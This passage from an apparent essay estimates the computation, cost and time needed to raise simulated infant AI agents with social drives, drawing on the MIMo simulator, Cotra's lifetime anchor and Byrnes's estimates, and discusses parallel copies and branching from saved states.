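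The second version of MIMo runs faster, but López and colleagues give no new figure. A designer could also save time by reading the senses less often. By default, Mattern and colleagues read them 100 times per simulated second, ten times as often as the nursery's infant makes a decision.

These times are for an infant without a caregiver. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, have since added a caregiver to MIMo. They recorded an actor holding and stroking a doll for up to 40 seconds at a time, then made a simulated woman repeat the movements with a passive infant. They don't report how fast this runs. Mattern and colleagues found that contact between body parts slows the simulation considerably, because the program has to spread each force over nearby touch sensors. Being hugged may therefore be among the slowest experiences to simulate, and a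 drive for touch would make it more frequent. Infants with the drive could take longer to simulate, so a researcher should give both groups the same number of steps, not the same amount of computer time.

### Thirty years at the scale of a brain

The small agents in these estimates may lack the capacity for the concepts that Byrnes's social drives act on. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made an estimate for a learner as large as a human brain in a 2020 draft report. She called it the lifetime anchor and used it as one of several ways to estimate when AI might transform the world. It assumes that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that growing up takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds:

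10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra put the price at about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied the computation by a factor centred on 1,000 because she expected artificial learners to be less efficient than brains. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast, partly because many existing networks needed far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime.

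*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) gives the estimate more weight. It assumes that the brain uses an undiscovered learning algorithm fundamentally different from those of today's networks, though Byrnes says he doesn't fully believe this. If the assumption is right, the data needs of current networks are a poor guide to the computation required. The factor of 1,000 could even be below 1, since code may need less computation than the neurons it replaces. For example, a programmer who understood a 30-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm could replace it with one line of code for a wave.

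To estimate how long training would take, Byrnes started from AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that used about 10²³ operations in 14 days of training. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days, with the agent experiencing about 80 seconds per real second. The estimate holds only if the algorithm is at least as easy to divide among chips as AlphaStar's training was.

A comparison based on how fast processors can exchange signals looks much worse. By that measure, the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain in real time, so a 30-year childhood might take decades. Byrnes doubted this because most connections in the brain are short. He roughly estimated that if 400 chips each handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, only about one signal in a thousand would have to pass between chips. He admitted he was no expert on parallel computing.

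At 2026 prices, the computation is cheaper. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in machine learning. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 10²⁴ operations take about 694,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.9 million at $2.74 an hour. With Cotra's factor of 1,000, the price would be $1.9 billion. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The B200 is a little over twice as fast in the same arithmetic, so the H100 seems cheaper for this job, although the B200 would finish sooner.

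With 400 H100s, the 30 years would take about 72 days, roughly half of Byrnes's estimate, and the simulation would run 150 times faster than real life. At ten decisions per subjective second, the chips would have about 0.7 milliseconds for each decision, including communication between chips. With 4,000 chips, they would have 0.07 milliseconds. At some point, communication takes longer than the calculations and extra chips no longer help, so the 140-day figure depends heavily on how the work is divided among the chips.

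A five-year childhood would take a sixth of this computation and cost about $320,000. Eighty childhoods would cost about $25 million, and giving each infant a mother, a nanny and a grandmother with brains of the same size would bring the total to about $100 million. Byrnes expects building a capable AI to take only one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller studies, and thinks engineers could probably repair a run that went wrong instead of starting again. Neither would save much in a comparison of drives, because that requires many lives, each with the same drive from start to finish.

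The caregiver can also limit how fast the childhood runs. If a real person plays the role, five years of waking life take 21,900 hours of that person's time, however fast the chips are. Byrnes considered a similar limit, in which an AI could learn only by handling real objects and talking to people, but thought it highly unlikely because an AI can go through videos, books and virtual worlds faster. An agent whose social drive responds to a caregiver's reactions can't learn in the same way from a video of someone else's caregiver, so a fast childhood needs simulated caregivers who react convincingly.

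### Could ten copies share one childhood?

Byrnes's estimate of the wait assumes the worst case, in which an agent has to live through all its experiences one after another. A commenter objected that machine learning already avoids this, since many copies of an agent can practise at once and send what they learn to one central network. If that worked for a brain-like agent, ten copies living for six months each could give one agent five years of experience.

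In reply, Byrnes imagined ten copies of a mind like an eight-year-old's, each spending an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle. He asked whether anybody could then merge them into one child who had learned everything. He was cautiously optimistic, provided that the subjects were different enough and the copies merged often. But some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponents, and he didn't know how much time merging would save.

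The commenter's case is strong for skills. Each experience gives only a noisy indication of how to change the network, and averaging over many experiences makes that indication more reliable. Animals can't split and merge, so their learning in sequence is no evidence that their learning algorithms require it.

Relationships are harder to merge. Suppose ten copies of the infant spend an afternoon with ten copies of the nanny, and one infant bites her. A program can average the ten updates to the infants' networks, but it also has to decide what the nanny remembers. If it keeps the memory of a nanny who wasn't bitten, the merged infant will have learned from a bite that this nanny never received. If it averages the nannies' networks too, the merged nanny may become slightly wary of an infant who was gentle in nine afternoons out of ten, a history that no single nanny experienced. The ten afternoons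 also build no more trust than one would, because no copy of the nanny has seen the infant come back the next day.

Parallel experience can also hide loss of plasticity that would appear in a single life. Tang and colleagues cite recent work in which training on many worlds at once reduced this loss. An infant raised through a thousand bodies might therefore still be able to learn at age five, when one with the same drive but a single body could not. For a study of how a drive affects one child, it is safer to use parallel computing to raise separate children than to give one child many bodies.

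### Branching from a saved state

A laboratory can save computation by letting several lives share their early years. Suppose it raises one infant to the age of four, saves the complete state of the infant and household, and starts ten versions of the fifth year from that file. The cost is 4 + 10 = 14 agent-years, compared with 50 for ten separate childhoods. More generally, for n lives of five years that split at age s:

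agent-years = s + n × (5 − s)

Branching doesn't shorten the first wait, since the researcher still has to simulate four years and then a fifth, which takes nine days at 1,000 steps a second. But if the researcher thinks of an eleventh version a month later, it takes less than two days, because only the fifth year has to be run.

How hard it is to save the complete state depends on the simulator. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot simulator that keeps all of each world's changing state in an explicit data structure. This design lets the simulator run in parallel, and it should also make a world easy to copy. The saved file must also include the learner's state, which is more than the network's weights. If the infant learns with Adam and replay, for example, the file needs Adam's running averages and the stored experiences, or every branch will begin with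 a small disturbance that wasn't in the original life.

The method suits drives that start late. Suppose a designer wants to test an interest in other children that switches on at age four. The drive has no effect before then, so the branches with and without it can share the first four years without losing anything. Sharing those years also makes the comparison more precise, because both branches have the same mother, habits and early chance events.

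Ten branches from one file all start as the same child, so if that child is unusually timid, all ten will start out timid. A researcher therefore needs several early childhoods as well. One good design raises ten infants to the age of four and gives each of them nine one-year branches, one for each of eight late drives and one with no new drive. Each infant and its branches take 4 + 9 = 13 agent-years, so the whole experiment takes 130. Ninety separate childhoods would take 450.

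The researcher can also test each four-year-old before running its branches. If one can no longer learn a simple puzzle, its fifth year will provide little evidence about any drive. Excluding it affects all nine conditions equally, but the results then apply only to infants that can still learn at four.

Sharing the early part of childhood between runs saves less when the drive starts earlier. Testing ten versions of a fear of strangers that switches on at eight months takes about 44 agent-years, compared with 50 without sharing. If a drive acts from birth, such as a reward for touch, s is zero and the runs can share nothing, because splitting them later would test only the effect of losing the reward or getting it late. Eight such drives, with ten infants each and ten more for comparison, therefore take the full 450 agent-years.
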